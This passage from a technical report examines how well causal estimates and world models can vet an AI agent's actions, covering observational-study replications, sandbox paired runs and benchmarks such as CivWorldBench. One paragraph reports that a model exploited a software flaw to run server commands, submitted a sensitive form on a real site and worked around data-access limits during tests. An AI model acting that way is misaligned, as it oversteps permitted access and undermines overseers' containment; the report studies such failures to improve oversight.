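For any yes-or-no outcome, these worst-case bounds on an effect are 100 percentage points apart. Each record shows only one of a patient's two possible outcomes, so the data halve the initial range of −100 to +100. The bounds always include zero, so logged data alone can't show whether an action helps or harms, however many records there are.

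Worst-case bounds are sometimes useful when a gate may need to know only whether an action's risk is below some limit. Suppose an agent published its report in 95% of past cases, and 1% of those publications caused a privacy breach. If it had published every time, the breach rate would have been between 0.95% and 5.95%, whatever the reason it didn't publish in the rest. But if the agent had published in only 5% of cases, with the same breach rate among those publications, the range for publishing every time would be 0.05% to 95.05%. The bounds can therefore support permission for routine actions, provided that future cases resemble past ones, but are almost useless for rare ones.

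Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on the strength of hidden confounding. In the drug example, suppose the two groups of patients would have differed in survival by at most Δ points if doctors had treated them alike. The untreated patients' survival with the drug is then within Δ of 67%, and the treated patients' survival without it is within Δ of 82%. Each group is half the total, so average survival with the drug and average survival without it can each shift by at most Δ/2. The effect therefore lies between −15 − Δ and −15 + Δ points.

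| Largest difference allowed (Δ) | Range for the drug's effect |
|---|---|
| 0 points | −15 |
| 10 points | −25 to −5 |
| 15 points | −30 to 0 |
| 24 points | −39 to +9 |

The range first reaches zero when the allowed difference between the groups is 15 points, which analysts call the breakdown value. The groups actually differ by 21 points with the drug and 24 without it, because four in five treated patients were severe cases, compared with one in five untreated patients. An analyst who allowed for a difference of 10 points, thinking that generous, would have reported a fairly narrow range with the wrong sign.

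The method depends on a sensible limit on how strong a missing factor could be. Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation*, develop a version for studies that compare how outcomes change over time in treated and untreated groups. They express the limit as the share of the remaining variation, in treatment and in outcomes, that a missing factor could explain. To choose it, they suggest benchmarking, in which the analyst leaves out a known confounder, measures how much it explains, and asks whether the missing factor could be as strong. This helps if the records include factors of comparable importance. In the hospital, how strongly age or sex confounds the comparison would be a poor guide to how strongly severity does, because severity is what the doctors were looking at.

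### Job training, forty years on

The best-known check of these methods against an experiment is Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of National Supported Work, a programme that trained people with very poor job prospects. The programme assigned people at random, and the experiment showed that it raised later earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the randomized control group with people from two national surveys to test whether standard statistical methods could recover those figures.

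The non-experimental methods LaLonde tested mostly failed to reproduce the experimental result. Imbens and Xu recount that his regression estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, which would mean that training lowered earnings. The survey groups he used for comparison were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the training, men in the experiment earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. LaLonde also tried models that, like instrumental variables, can rely on factors that influence enrolment but not earnings. Their estimates were somewhat closer to the experimental result, but they depended on which factors he chose, and he had no clear reason to prefer one choice.

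In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also available, and compared trainees only with survey respondents who had a similar estimated probability of being in the programme. Their results were close to the experimental figure of $1,794 for that subset.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the same data with ten methods, including recent ones based on machine learning. With one survey as the comparison group, all the estimates were positive and several were close to the experimental benchmark of $1,794. After they removed people without a good counterpart in the other group, the estimates clustered around the new benchmark of $1,911. With the other survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After the same trimming, they were all negative, while the benchmark was $306, but the trimmed samples were too small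 for this difference to be statistically significant.

A placebo test suggests that even the good matches were partly luck. Imbens and Xu estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before it started, when the true effect had to be zero. Every method produced a large negative estimate when survey respondents served as controls. The trainees evidently differed from similar-looking respondents in some way that the adjustment did not account for. Without the experiment, nobody could have known that the $1,794 estimates were about right, and the failed placebo test would have been a good reason to distrust them.

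The estimates for particular kinds of people were less accurate than the estimates of the average effect. In the experimental data, the estimated effect ranged from −$236 to $3,817 across trainees. With the more favourable survey as the comparison group, it ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and over a quarter of the trainees appeared to lose money from the programme. A gate that used these estimates to decide case by case would have refused training to many people who stood to gain from it, even though its estimate of the average effect was accurate.

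Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts, which recorded six years of earnings before each win. The placebo tests came out well, and they consider these observational estimates credible.

### 663 advertising campaigns

LaLonde's data covered a few hundred trainees and about ten background variables. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether modern data would do better, using 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook, with about 7.9 billion observations and over 5,000 features for each user. They chose the experiments to be representative of the large ones that advertisers run on Facebook in the United States.

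In each experiment, a randomly chosen control group could not see the ad. To imitate an advertiser without such a group, the team ignored the control group and compared users who saw the ad with eligible users who happened not to. They adjusted for differences between these users in two ways. Stratified matching compares users with a similar estimated probability of seeing the ad. Double machine learning trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then looks for a relationship between what the two models leave unexplained.

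The published version of *Close Enough?* gives these medians for lift, the percentage by which an ad raises the outcome:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratified matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser who relied on the better method would typically have believed that an ad raised purchases by about 25%, when it actually raised them by 5%. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap, because there were billions of observations. Gordon and colleagues consider the gap more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook auctions each ad space, and the result depends partly on how likely the user is to respond. Users who see an ad are therefore more likely to buy even without it, and Facebook keeps too little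 information from each auction for anyone to correct for this selection later.

The methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers and for those where more of the eligible users had not seen the ad. To fix the problem, a platform would have to store the data needed to calculate the probability that an ad enters each auction, wins it and appears on the screen. Gordon and colleagues doubt that this would be worth the cost to an advertising company, which can run experiments instead. The developer of an AI agent is better placed because it can log such probabilities from the start.

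### Drug trials rebuilt from insurance claims

The largest coordinated test in medicine is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports its attempts to reproduce 32 drug trials using three US databases of insurance claims. For each trial, the team matched new users of one drug with new users of another on more than 100 characteristics. They registered every protocol before comparing the drugs' outcomes.

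They measured success in several ways. An emulation has estimate agreement if its result falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. It has standardized-difference agreement if

|θ_trial − θ_emulation| / √(σ²_trial + σ²_emulation) < 1.96,

where θ is the estimated effect (usually the logarithm of a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups) and σ is its standard error. This second test asks whether the gap is larger than chance would easily explain, so a vague trial is easy to agree with. One prostate cancer trial, PRONOUNCE, ended early with a hazard ratio anywhere from 0.59 to 2.79, and almost any emulation would have passed.

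*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combined 106 such pairs from 49 studies, including most of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs.

| Comparisons | Pairs | Standardized-difference agreement | Estimate agreement | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 75% | 66% | 0.82 |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, closer emulations | 16 | 88% | 88% | 0.93 |
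| 2026 meta-analysis, all | 106 | 79% | 69% | 0.58 |
| 2026 meta-analysis, closer emulations | 62 | 87% | 79% | 0.83 |

These rates should be compared with those of a repeated trial, not with 100%. If researchers repeated a randomized trial exactly, with the same number of patients, the standardized difference between the two estimates would be below 1.96 about 95% of the time, and the new estimate would fall inside the first trial's confidence interval about 83% of the time. Large databases can give more precise estimates than a trial, which raises the 83% somewhat. The rates for the closer emulations are not far below those of a second trial. For the other 44 pairs in the meta-analysis, the two rates work out to 68% and 55%, respectively.

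Across all 106 pairs, the emulated effect divided by the trial's effect averaged 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.03, so the average error was close to zero. But in 41% of pairs the emulation was off by 20% or more, and in 17% the ratio was outside the range 0.70 to 1.43. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found the same pattern in an older kind of evidence. It compared observational studies with trials across 29 reviews and found little difference on average, but "extreme" differences in 43.2% of comparisons. A gate has to rule on one action at a time, so a small average error across many drugs doesn't show that its individual decisions would be reliable.

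Some of the misses were serious. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, in favour of the new treatment. The emulation gave 1.13, with a confidence interval entirely above 1, which favoured the other treatment. The emulation had passed a placebo-style check for bias, in which the team expected no difference in pneumonia between the treatments and found none. Passing such a check therefore does not guarantee that an emulation gets the direction of the main effect right.

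Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *DESIGN DIFFERENCES EXPLAIN VARIATION IN RESULTS*, argue that many disagreements arise because the trial and the emulation answer different questions. Patients entering IMPACT, for example, had to stop their usual maintenance medicines, which ordinary care does not require. They found that three features accounted for most of the variation beyond chance in 29 pairs of trials and emulations: stopping existing treatment on entry, starting treatment in hospital (where claims data don't record drugs), and effects that take a long time to appear. This is plausible, but they chose the three from ten candidates after the results were known, by comparing 1,024 possible models. Even if they are right, a gate that approves an action because the records answer a slightly different question has still made a mistake.

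### Why medicine does better than advertising

Much of the difference comes from who chooses the action and why. A doctor choosing between two drugs for the same condition often has reasons that have little to do with the patient's prospects, such as habit or what the insurer covers. Facebook's system chooses users partly because it predicts that they will respond, which is the outcome the analyst wants to measure. It also uses recent information that the analyst never sees.

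Comparing new users of two similar drugs also leaves less to correct statistically. Of the 30 trials for which Wang and Schneeweiss could pool their databases, the unadjusted comparison fell inside the trial's confidence interval in 13, and adjustment raised this to 21. Medical studies also had trouble when the patients they compared were less alike. In SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a diabetes drug against placebo, the researchers emulating the trial had to use patients on a much cheaper, older drug in place of the placebo group. Claims data contain little information about wealth, and the emulation found a 19% reduction in heart problems where the trial had found none.

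An agent's own choices can resemble either case. If it chooses fairly arbitrarily between two equivalent tools, its logs may give a decent estimate of how their results differ. If it takes a risky step only when it has evidence, not recorded in the logs, that the step will work, the logs will make the step look safer than it would be under a rule that always permitted it.

### Choosing trials that can be emulated

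The results also differ because Gordon's team wanted a representative set of experiments, while RCT-DUPLICATE deliberately chose favourable ones. Claims data had to record each trial's treatments, outcomes and major confounders, and include enough patients, with good balance after matching. The team made these checks without seeing outcomes by treatment, so it wasn't picking trials it already knew would agree. But the 75% is a success rate for questions that suit the data, and is weak evidence about other questions.

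Cancer trials are harder to emulate with these data because they often depend on scans and laboratory results. Huang and colleagues found that emulations of cancer trials could reproduce only 228 of the trials' 568 eligibility criteria. Only 9 of 21 emulations produced an estimate inside the trial's confidence interval and also matched the trial's result on statistical significance. By their count, 21 of 32 emulations in RCT-DUPLICATE did both.

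Selection also makes the right answer easier to guess. Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*, examined 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE trials and found that 26 had met their own goal of showing that a drug was better than the alternative or at least not much worse. Someone who predicted success every time, without analysing any data, would have been right in 90% of cases. The correlation between effect sizes is better evidence of skill, but removing one or two unusual trials gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

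Hindsight is a further problem for the meta-analysis. Every emulation was done after its trial had been published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. Investigators who knew a trial's result could have adjusted their methods until they matched it, or left a mismatch unpublished. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 cases in which the observational study preceded the trial. Those observational studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, although they did not use the stricter emulation designs.

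Predictions made before the result is known avoid this problem, but there are few of them. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) lists seven trials whose results the project predicted while they were under way. Six have reported, some only in part or after stopping early, and in four of them the prediction fell inside the trial's confidence interval. For the diabetes trial SOUL, the project predicted a hazard ratio of 0.85 and the actual one was 0.86, while the unadjusted data gave 0.54. One of the two misses was for a trial the team had classed as a close emulation. Four out of six is in line with the 69% in the meta-analysis, but six trials are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

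The project's leaders now propose using such comparisons for calibration. An analyst first reproduces a trial whose result is known, then applies the same data and methods to a related question that no trial has answered, and corrects the new estimate by the error found in the first step. A developer could do the same with a world model by checking its predictions about experimentally tested actions before relying on its predictions about similar ones. The method assumes that the error carries over, an assumption labeled "untestable" in the presentation. When the team tried this on an injected and a swallowed form of the same diabetes drug, the estimated error in the first step was small but changed sign depending on how they adjusted for confounding. Allowing for that uncertainty made the estimated range for the second form wide.

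## Sandbox experiments that run the same situation with and without an action

A patient's file shows what happened with the drug or what happened without it, never both. A sandbox, which is a contained and usually simulated environment, lets a developer see both. The developer saves the complete state of the environment, runs it forward with the action, restores the saved state, and runs it forward again without the action. The difference between the two results is the action's effect in that situation. The world model forecasts both runs, and the developer compares the difference between its forecasts with the difference in the sandbox. For a starting state *s*, an action *a* and a reference action *a₀* (often "do nothing"):

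true effect = outcome(s, a) − outcome(s, a₀)

predicted effect = forecast(s, a) − forecast(s, a₀)

In a paired intervention, the developer chooses which run gets the action, so hidden factors can't influence that choice. The developer can also try actions that don't appear in any log, which makes overlap less of a problem. Several teams ran such tests in 2026 on models of simulated robots and of a strategy game. Many of the predicted effects were less accurate than a forecast of no effect.

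### Good forecasts with wrong effects

Suppose a current carries a boat 100 metres in a minute, and a burst from the engine would add 2 metres. One model predicts the drift perfectly but leaves out the engine. Another is wrong about the drift by 5 metres but predicts the engine's effect exactly.

| | Without the engine | With the engine | Largest forecast error | Effect of the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
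| Sandbox | 100 m | 102 m | | 2 m |
| Model that ignores the engine | 100 m | 100 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| Model that misjudges the current | 105 m | 107 m | 5 m | 2 m |

The model that ignores the engine scores better on an ordinary accuracy test, even though that model is useless for deciding whether to run the engine. The other model scores better on the paired test, because subtracting the forecast without the engine running from the forecast with it running removes any error they share.

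*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that current evaluations focus much more on output quality than on whether predictions change properly with actions. It describes a test that starts twice from the same state, changes one action, and measures how far the model's forecasts diverge. This would expose the model that ignores the engine, but a model can react strongly to an action and still be wrong about what the action does. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) acknowledges that its own measurements show whether a model responds to actions, but not whether the response is in the right direction. Checking the direction requires comparing the model's forecasts with what happens in the sandbox.

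*WorldSimProbe* (2026) contains more than 18,000 controlled cases from three robot simulators. To locate errors, it checks separately whether a model predicts the right robot motion from a command and whether it predicts how the surroundings respond to that motion. A model could predict the arm's motion correctly and still be wrong about whether a cup falls over.

### Reruns and placebos

If the environment involves chance, two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the action. *Look Back* (2026) gives the example of deciding when to shelter from the weather. If a simulator generates a new sky for each run, a lucky sky can hide the benefit of sheltering earlier. The solution is to give both runs the same random events. With *σ* as the standard deviation of the outcome and *ρ* as the correlation between the two runs,

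variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 10 points from run to run and the action changes it by 1 point. With independent runs, a developer needs 800 pairs to get the standard error of the average effect down to half a point. If sharing random events within each pair raises the correlation between the two outcomes to 0.99, 8 pairs are enough.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this the same-world constraint, and it can be hard to satisfy. A simulator typically draws its random numbers from one long sequence. If the action causes one extra draw, every later event gets a different number, and a battle on the far side of the map may end differently even though nothing in the simulated world connects it to the action. Saving and reloading can also change what happens next.

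Two more runs help measure these disturbances. A rerun with no change shows whether the environment replays faithfully. A placebo run includes the same kind of edit as the real one, but so small or irrelevant that it should hardly matter. If the placebo changes the outcome about as much as the real edit does, the experiment has mostly measured noise.

Running a situation with and without an action under the same random events also shows whether the action changed the outcome in that particular case, which no log can show. *WhatIf* (2026) gives an example with two worlds. In one, the action has no effect, and in the other it reverses every outcome, so that good luck leads to a bad outcome and bad luck to a good one. If good and bad luck are equally likely, the outcomes with and without the action have the same distribution in both worlds. A gate must decide before the luck is known, so it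 can treat the two worlds alike. The difference matters after an accident, when investigators may want to know whether a different action would have prevented it.

*Counterfactual World Models* approximates answers to such questions by adding the model's predicted effect of switching actions to the observed outcome. On four simulators, this raised the share of variation explained from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining the models. The method assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, and it needs the model to predict effects correctly.

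### A running robot

Many world models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next list instead of predicting speeds or positions directly. To score such a model, a tester needs a readout, a formula that converts the list into a physical quantity, and a poor readout can make a good model look bad. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) addresses this problem with three checks in a fixed order.

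The capture check tests whether the readout can recover the quantity from the latent states of real situations. Real-effect resolvability also requires the readout to detect the difference the action made between the real end states of the paired runs. Vakalis tests propagation only in models that pass both checks, so a model that fails either one gets no verdict on propagation. The propagation test applies the same readout to the end states the model imagines and compares the imagined effect with the real one.

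The main experiment used Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Vakalis built 96 groups of test cases, each with three starting states and six paired changes to the motor commands, and measured the speed of the robot's torso five steps later. The second task was Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. A negative score for predicted effects means the model did worse than a forecast of no effect.

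| Task and model | Current quantity, from real states | Effect, from real end states | Effect, from imagined end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel's predictions clearly changed with the motor commands. The predicted change in the whole latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means identical directions. But the predicted effect on speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times as large, so a tester who looked only at the whole latent state would have thought the model was fairly good. If a predicted effect is unrelated to the real one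 and *g* times as large, its squared error is 1 + g² times the variation in the real effects, which gives an R² of −g². For *g* between 1.7 and 2.6, that is −2.9 to −6.8, about what Vakalis measured.

PreJEPA failed more mildly, predicting almost no effect. On Finger Spin, the three versions of LeWorldModel differed only in their random training seed, yet one did worse than a forecast of no effect and the other two did moderately well. A good result for one trained model is therefore weak evidence about another of the same design. In all 11 cases, the same readout gave reliably less accurate results from imagined end states than from real ones.

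Even from real end states, the Cheetah readout recovers less than a fifth of the variation in effects. This limits how well any model could score, but it doesn't explain scores far below zero. A planner might extract more from the imagined states than the readout does, and Vakalis doesn't claim that planning with these models fails. That defence is less convincing for a licensing model, because something has to convert its imagined states into a verdict on the action.

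Other measures gave little warning. On a coarser test of predicted outcomes, LeWorldModel's error was about 0.46 times that of TD-MPC2, a model trained with task rewards. Vakalis also compared five sizes of TD-MPC2. The largest was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting how actions change the robot's motion, and its running performance collapsed. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but they show that a model can predict rewards well and still fail seriously.

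The three checks are often inconclusive. When Vakalis applied them to three newly trained TD-MPC2 models, every model failed at capture or real-effect resolvability in every condition, so the test could not show whether the models predicted effects well.

### When copies of a model disagree

Developers can't run a paired test on every proposal an agent makes, so a gate also needs a way to detect unreliable forecasts at the moment of decision. The standard candidate is ensemble disagreement, in which developers train several copies of the model from different random starting points and treat a forecast as doubtful where the copies differ.

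Vakalis tested this signal with the five versions of PreJEPA. It was quite useful for actions like those in the training data, where the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.678. For random actions the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero, probably because the copies learned from the same data and can make the same mistake where there was little data. Vakalis also cites work by Berger and colleagues in which disagreement sometimes fell while the physical error grew.

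One remedy, adding a penalty for distance from the training data, slightly improved the ranking of errors for PreJEPA. When Vakalis applied the same formula to other models, it did slightly worse than disagreement alone.

| Models | Disagreement alone | Disagreement plus distance | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

Disagreement between the copies was informative across these tests as a whole, which included both familiar and unfamiliar situations. It seems sensible for a gate to refuse an action when the copies disagree strongly, but their agreement about an unfamiliar action is a much weaker reason to permit it.

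### Training on small deviations

The choice of training data can improve predicted effects considerably. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, studied two simulated tasks for a robot arm, pushing a cube to a goal (Push) and inserting a peg into a box (Peg). Their action-perturbation score is the total error in the predicted effects divided by the total size of the true effects:

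AP = Σ‖predicted effect − true effect‖ / Σ‖true effect‖

A perfect model scores 0, a model that ignores the change in action scores 1, and a model that does worse than that scores above 1. The team took 50 trajectories and, at 86 moments in each, nudged one command in 8 random directions, for a total of 34,400 perturbations. They retrained only the part of the model that predicts change, using 100,000 interactions from each of three sources. The table gives the results five steps after a nudge of size 0.2.

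| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Expert demonstrations with random noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Even coverage of the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Best score the readout allows | | 0.37 | | 0.19 |

Adding noise to the expert's commands cut the AP score by about a seventh on Push and nearly half on Peg. One step after a nudge on Peg, the model trained with noise had an AP score of 0.65, and the model trained without it had a score of 0.89. Both had a state error of 0.025, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no difference between them.

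Noise probably helps for the same reason that an autopilot's random variation makes its log informative. But on Push, the noise-trained model was worse than the expert-trained one at both one step and ten steps, and at ten steps it scored above 1 on both tasks. Collecting noisy training data also means carrying out slightly wrong actions, which is harmless in a simulator but would be hard to justify with drug doses.

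If the simulator's state can be saved, a developer can train the model directly on actions that weren't logged. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) replaced the logged actions with randomly chosen ones and trained the model on what the simulator then produced. After this training, the part of the prediction that depended on the action was about as large as the part that didn't.

In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) trained a model to match the difference between paired runs, and trained a control model on the same runs as separate examples. Paired training reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4%, measured in the latent state. On a separate set of actions not filtered by outcome, its predictions of physical effects were 3% less accurate when the action moved the object. When the team trained and tested on natural sequences of actions, paired training reduced the physical error by 13.5%. The benefit therefore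 depends on training with the kinds of action the model will later judge.

Training from scratch in this way also made ordinary forecasts 51–53% less accurate on another robot task, though fine-tuning an existing model did not. A developer who trains on paired runs needs fresh ones for testing, preferably with different kinds of action.

### Eleven language models and a strategy game

The world model in a gate for office software is more likely to be a language model than a model of robot motion. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested eleven language models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, expand and fight. The benchmark has 475 game worlds, with four decision points in each. From each suitable saved game, the team ran four versions of the future:

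- a control, with no edit
- a recheck, which repeats the control to confirm that the game replays faithfully
- a real edit, such as destroying a large city or adding 90 points to a civilization's aggression
- a placebo, such as destroying a small city or adding 3 points

The control has to start from the saved game, because reloading makes the computer players reconsider their form of government, which can change what follows. Even so, the edited and unedited runs didn't share all their random events, and only 13% of the saved turns the team compared were identical in both. On average, a placebo moved outcomes a little under half as far from the control as a new random seed did, although the two averages cover different sets of outcomes.

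Each language model read a history of the game and a description of the edit, then forecast quantities such as treasury, population and number of cities. Li's team took the difference between this forecast and the model's forecast without the edit as the predicted effect. They scored its size with a measure called Capture:

Capture = 1 − Σ|predicted effect − true effect| / Σ|true effect|

This score is 1 minus the same kind of ratio as in Gaggar's score, so a forecast of no effect scores 0 and anything worse scores below 0. In the main setting, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Yet ten of the eleven predicted the direction of the effect correctly 54% to 65% of the time.

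A simplified case shows how both can be true. Suppose all true effects have the same size, a model gets the direction right with probability *p*, and each predicted effect is *k* times the true size, where *k* is at least 1. A prediction in the right direction is off by k − 1 and one in the wrong direction by k + 1, so

Capture = 1 − [p(k − 1) + (1 − p)(k + 1)] = 2p − k

A model that predicts the right direction 64% of the time gets a Capture of +0.28 if its predictions are the right size, but −0.72 if they are twice the right size. A model that is often wrong about direction should therefore make small predictions, but most of these models made large ones. Depending on the model, 17–35% of the predictions in the right direction were more than twice the true size.

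Li's team estimate that, because of noise in the game, even perfect knowledge of the effects would score only about +0.39. Noise can't explain the negative scores, though, because a forecast of no effect always scores 0. The placebo results suggest that the models overreact. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its forecasts by an average of 0.17 units after both real edits and placebos. Claude Opus 5 changed its forecasts by an average of 0.07 units after real edits and 0.06 after placebos.

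For a gate, this may be a more serious problem than inaccurate sizes. A gate can still work if a forecast exaggerates a real danger, but it has to distinguish dangerous actions from trivial ones. If the model predicts about the same effect for both, the gate will either block a lot of harmless work or, with a looser threshold, let real dangers through.

Models that were good at ordinary forecasting did not reliably predict the effects of edits. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at forecasting quantities without an edit, but it got the direction of effects right only 57% of the time. Knowing the game's rules seems to help a great deal. When Li's team gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual, software tools and room for working notes, its Capture rose from −0.60 to +0.13, and it reacted much less to placebos than to real edits. Models with greater general ability also tended to have higher Capture. GPT-6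 Astra, a newer model that the team ran on a smaller sample, scored better overall on the benchmark than any of the eleven, so these results may understate what current models can do.

### What the sandbox leaves open

All these experiments check the world model's predictions against a simulator's output. If the simulator is wrong in the same way as the world model, the paired test will confirm the error. For example, if engineers built a simulated hospital from patient files that omit severity, paired runs would show the drug lowering survival by 15 points, when the drug actually raises survival by 7.5 points. Setting the action from outside removes confounding from the experiment but not from the data used to build the sandbox. A paired test is therefore evidence about real actions only to the extent that simulated trials agree with real ones.

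Pairs of real trials would avoid this problem, but physical systems rarely return to exactly the same state. Gaggar and colleagues say their method is limited to simulation for this reason. Resani and Shi note that real trials don't share the exact state or the same random events, so the difference between the trials is noisy and may be biased.

Software is a more favourable case because a developer can copy a virtual computer with all its real files and programs, let an agent publish a report inside the copy, and then restore the copy to its original state. But the copy leaves out the colleagues who would read the report and the outside services that would react to it, and some of the most important harms may depend on them.

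The measured effect of an action also depends on what it is compared with. Resani and Shi used "do nothing" as the reference action in one task and a mirrored motor command in another. When a gate refuses a step, the agent usually tries something else, so the relevant comparison is between the proposed action and its likely replacement. A test against doing nothing could correctly show that an action is harmful without showing that blocking it would help.

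Results apply most directly to the kinds of action the developer tried. Vakalis ran five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a shared set of tests and found large differences between sizes, and between actions from a trained policy and random ones. The number of pairs can also overstate coverage. If a developer ran 34,400 independent pairs and saw no dangerous mistake, the rate of such mistakes would be below about 0.009% with 95% confidence. But if the pairs came from only 50 independent trajectories, as in Gaggar's experiment, the developer could conclude only that fewer than about 6% of trajectories contain a mistake that the test would reveal. Neither bound applies to actions an agent found by searching for ones the gate will accept.

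Containment can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reviews four cases in which a simple misconfiguration left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on access to data. Some of the cases involved US government sites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

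Cutting off web access makes a sandbox safer but less like the place where the agent will work. Developers face a similar trade-off when choosing which actions to test. The most harmful actions are the riskiest to try, so developers have reason to leave them out or use milder substitutes. The test then provides the least evidence about the actions that a gate most needs to stop.

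## How well trials run inside a world model match real ones

Paired runs in a sandbox test a world model on one action at a time, but an agent takes many actions in a row, and developers usually want to know how often it will succeed or cause harm over a whole task. They can estimate this by running the agent's policy many times inside the world model, but checking the estimate requires comparing the results with trials outside it.

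Several robotics teams have compared trials run inside a world model with real ones, because real robot trials are slow and failures are easy to recognize. In the best comparisons, average success rates agree to within a few percentage points. Agreement is much weaker on how policies fail, and researchers have hardly measured it for actions that an optimizer chose using the model itself.

### Eight levels of evidence

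In a survey from June 2026, Yu and colleagues sort the evidence that developers offer for their world models into eight levels.

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| L0 | Do the generated images look realistic? |
| L1 | Does the forecast match recordings held back from training? |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? |
| L3 | Does it obey everyday physics? |
| L4 | Does changing the action change the result correctly? |
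| L5 | Does the model predict success, reward and rule violations correctly? |
| L6 | Do policies perform, or at least rank, the same inside the model as outside it? |
| L7 | Does using the model lead to better decisions? |

A model that ignores actions can do well on L0 to L3. Paired-intervention tests belong to L4 and trials of whole policies to L6. The levels don't form a single scale, since a model that generates no images can still be good for planning.

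Yu's team examined roughly forty works that use world models to evaluate, train or guide robots. The most common kinds of evidence were L1 and L7, and many works reported only those two. That evidence leaves the world model's own quality unclear, because a robot's final success also depends on the training method, the data and the program that scores outcomes. Only about a dozen works checked L6.

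### Objective mismatch

Good results at a lower level often don't hold at a higher one because models are trained for one purpose and used for another. Training usually minimizes error in predicting the next image or state, while the user wants decisions based on the model to turn out well. Researchers call this objective mismatch. A perfectly accurate model would serve both purposes, but every real model has limited capacity and makes some errors. The usual training objective doesn't distinguish errors that would change a decision from errors that wouldn't.

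In a video of a robot picking up a bowl, success may depend on the few pixels where the gripper meets the rim, but training on pixels counts an error there the same as an equal error in the grain of the table. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *GroundedDream* that as they kept training a video model on pixels, its pixel error continued to fall slowly, but its ability to tell successful action sequences from failed ones soon stopped improving.

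They then added a training signal that compares whole generated sequences with recordings of the same actions, using features that reflect how the scene changes rather than how it looks. On one set of simulated tasks, the chance that the model would score a failed sequence above a successful one fell from 29% to 15% (guessing would give 50%). On longer tasks, it fell only from 41% to 34%. These figures are especially relevant to a gate because it has to judge one proposal at a time.

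Two benchmarks that Yu and colleagues discuss show the same mismatch in other models. In WorldArena, the models with the best-looking videos were not consistently the most useful. In RoboWM-Bench, video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the generated movements.

### How an optimizer finds a model's errors

These errors do more harm when the model's scores are used to choose the best plan. Suppose 100 plans are equally good in reality, and the model's score for each has a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The score of a plan picked at random will be right on average, but the highest-scoring plan will be overrated by about 25 points on average, because the largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations.

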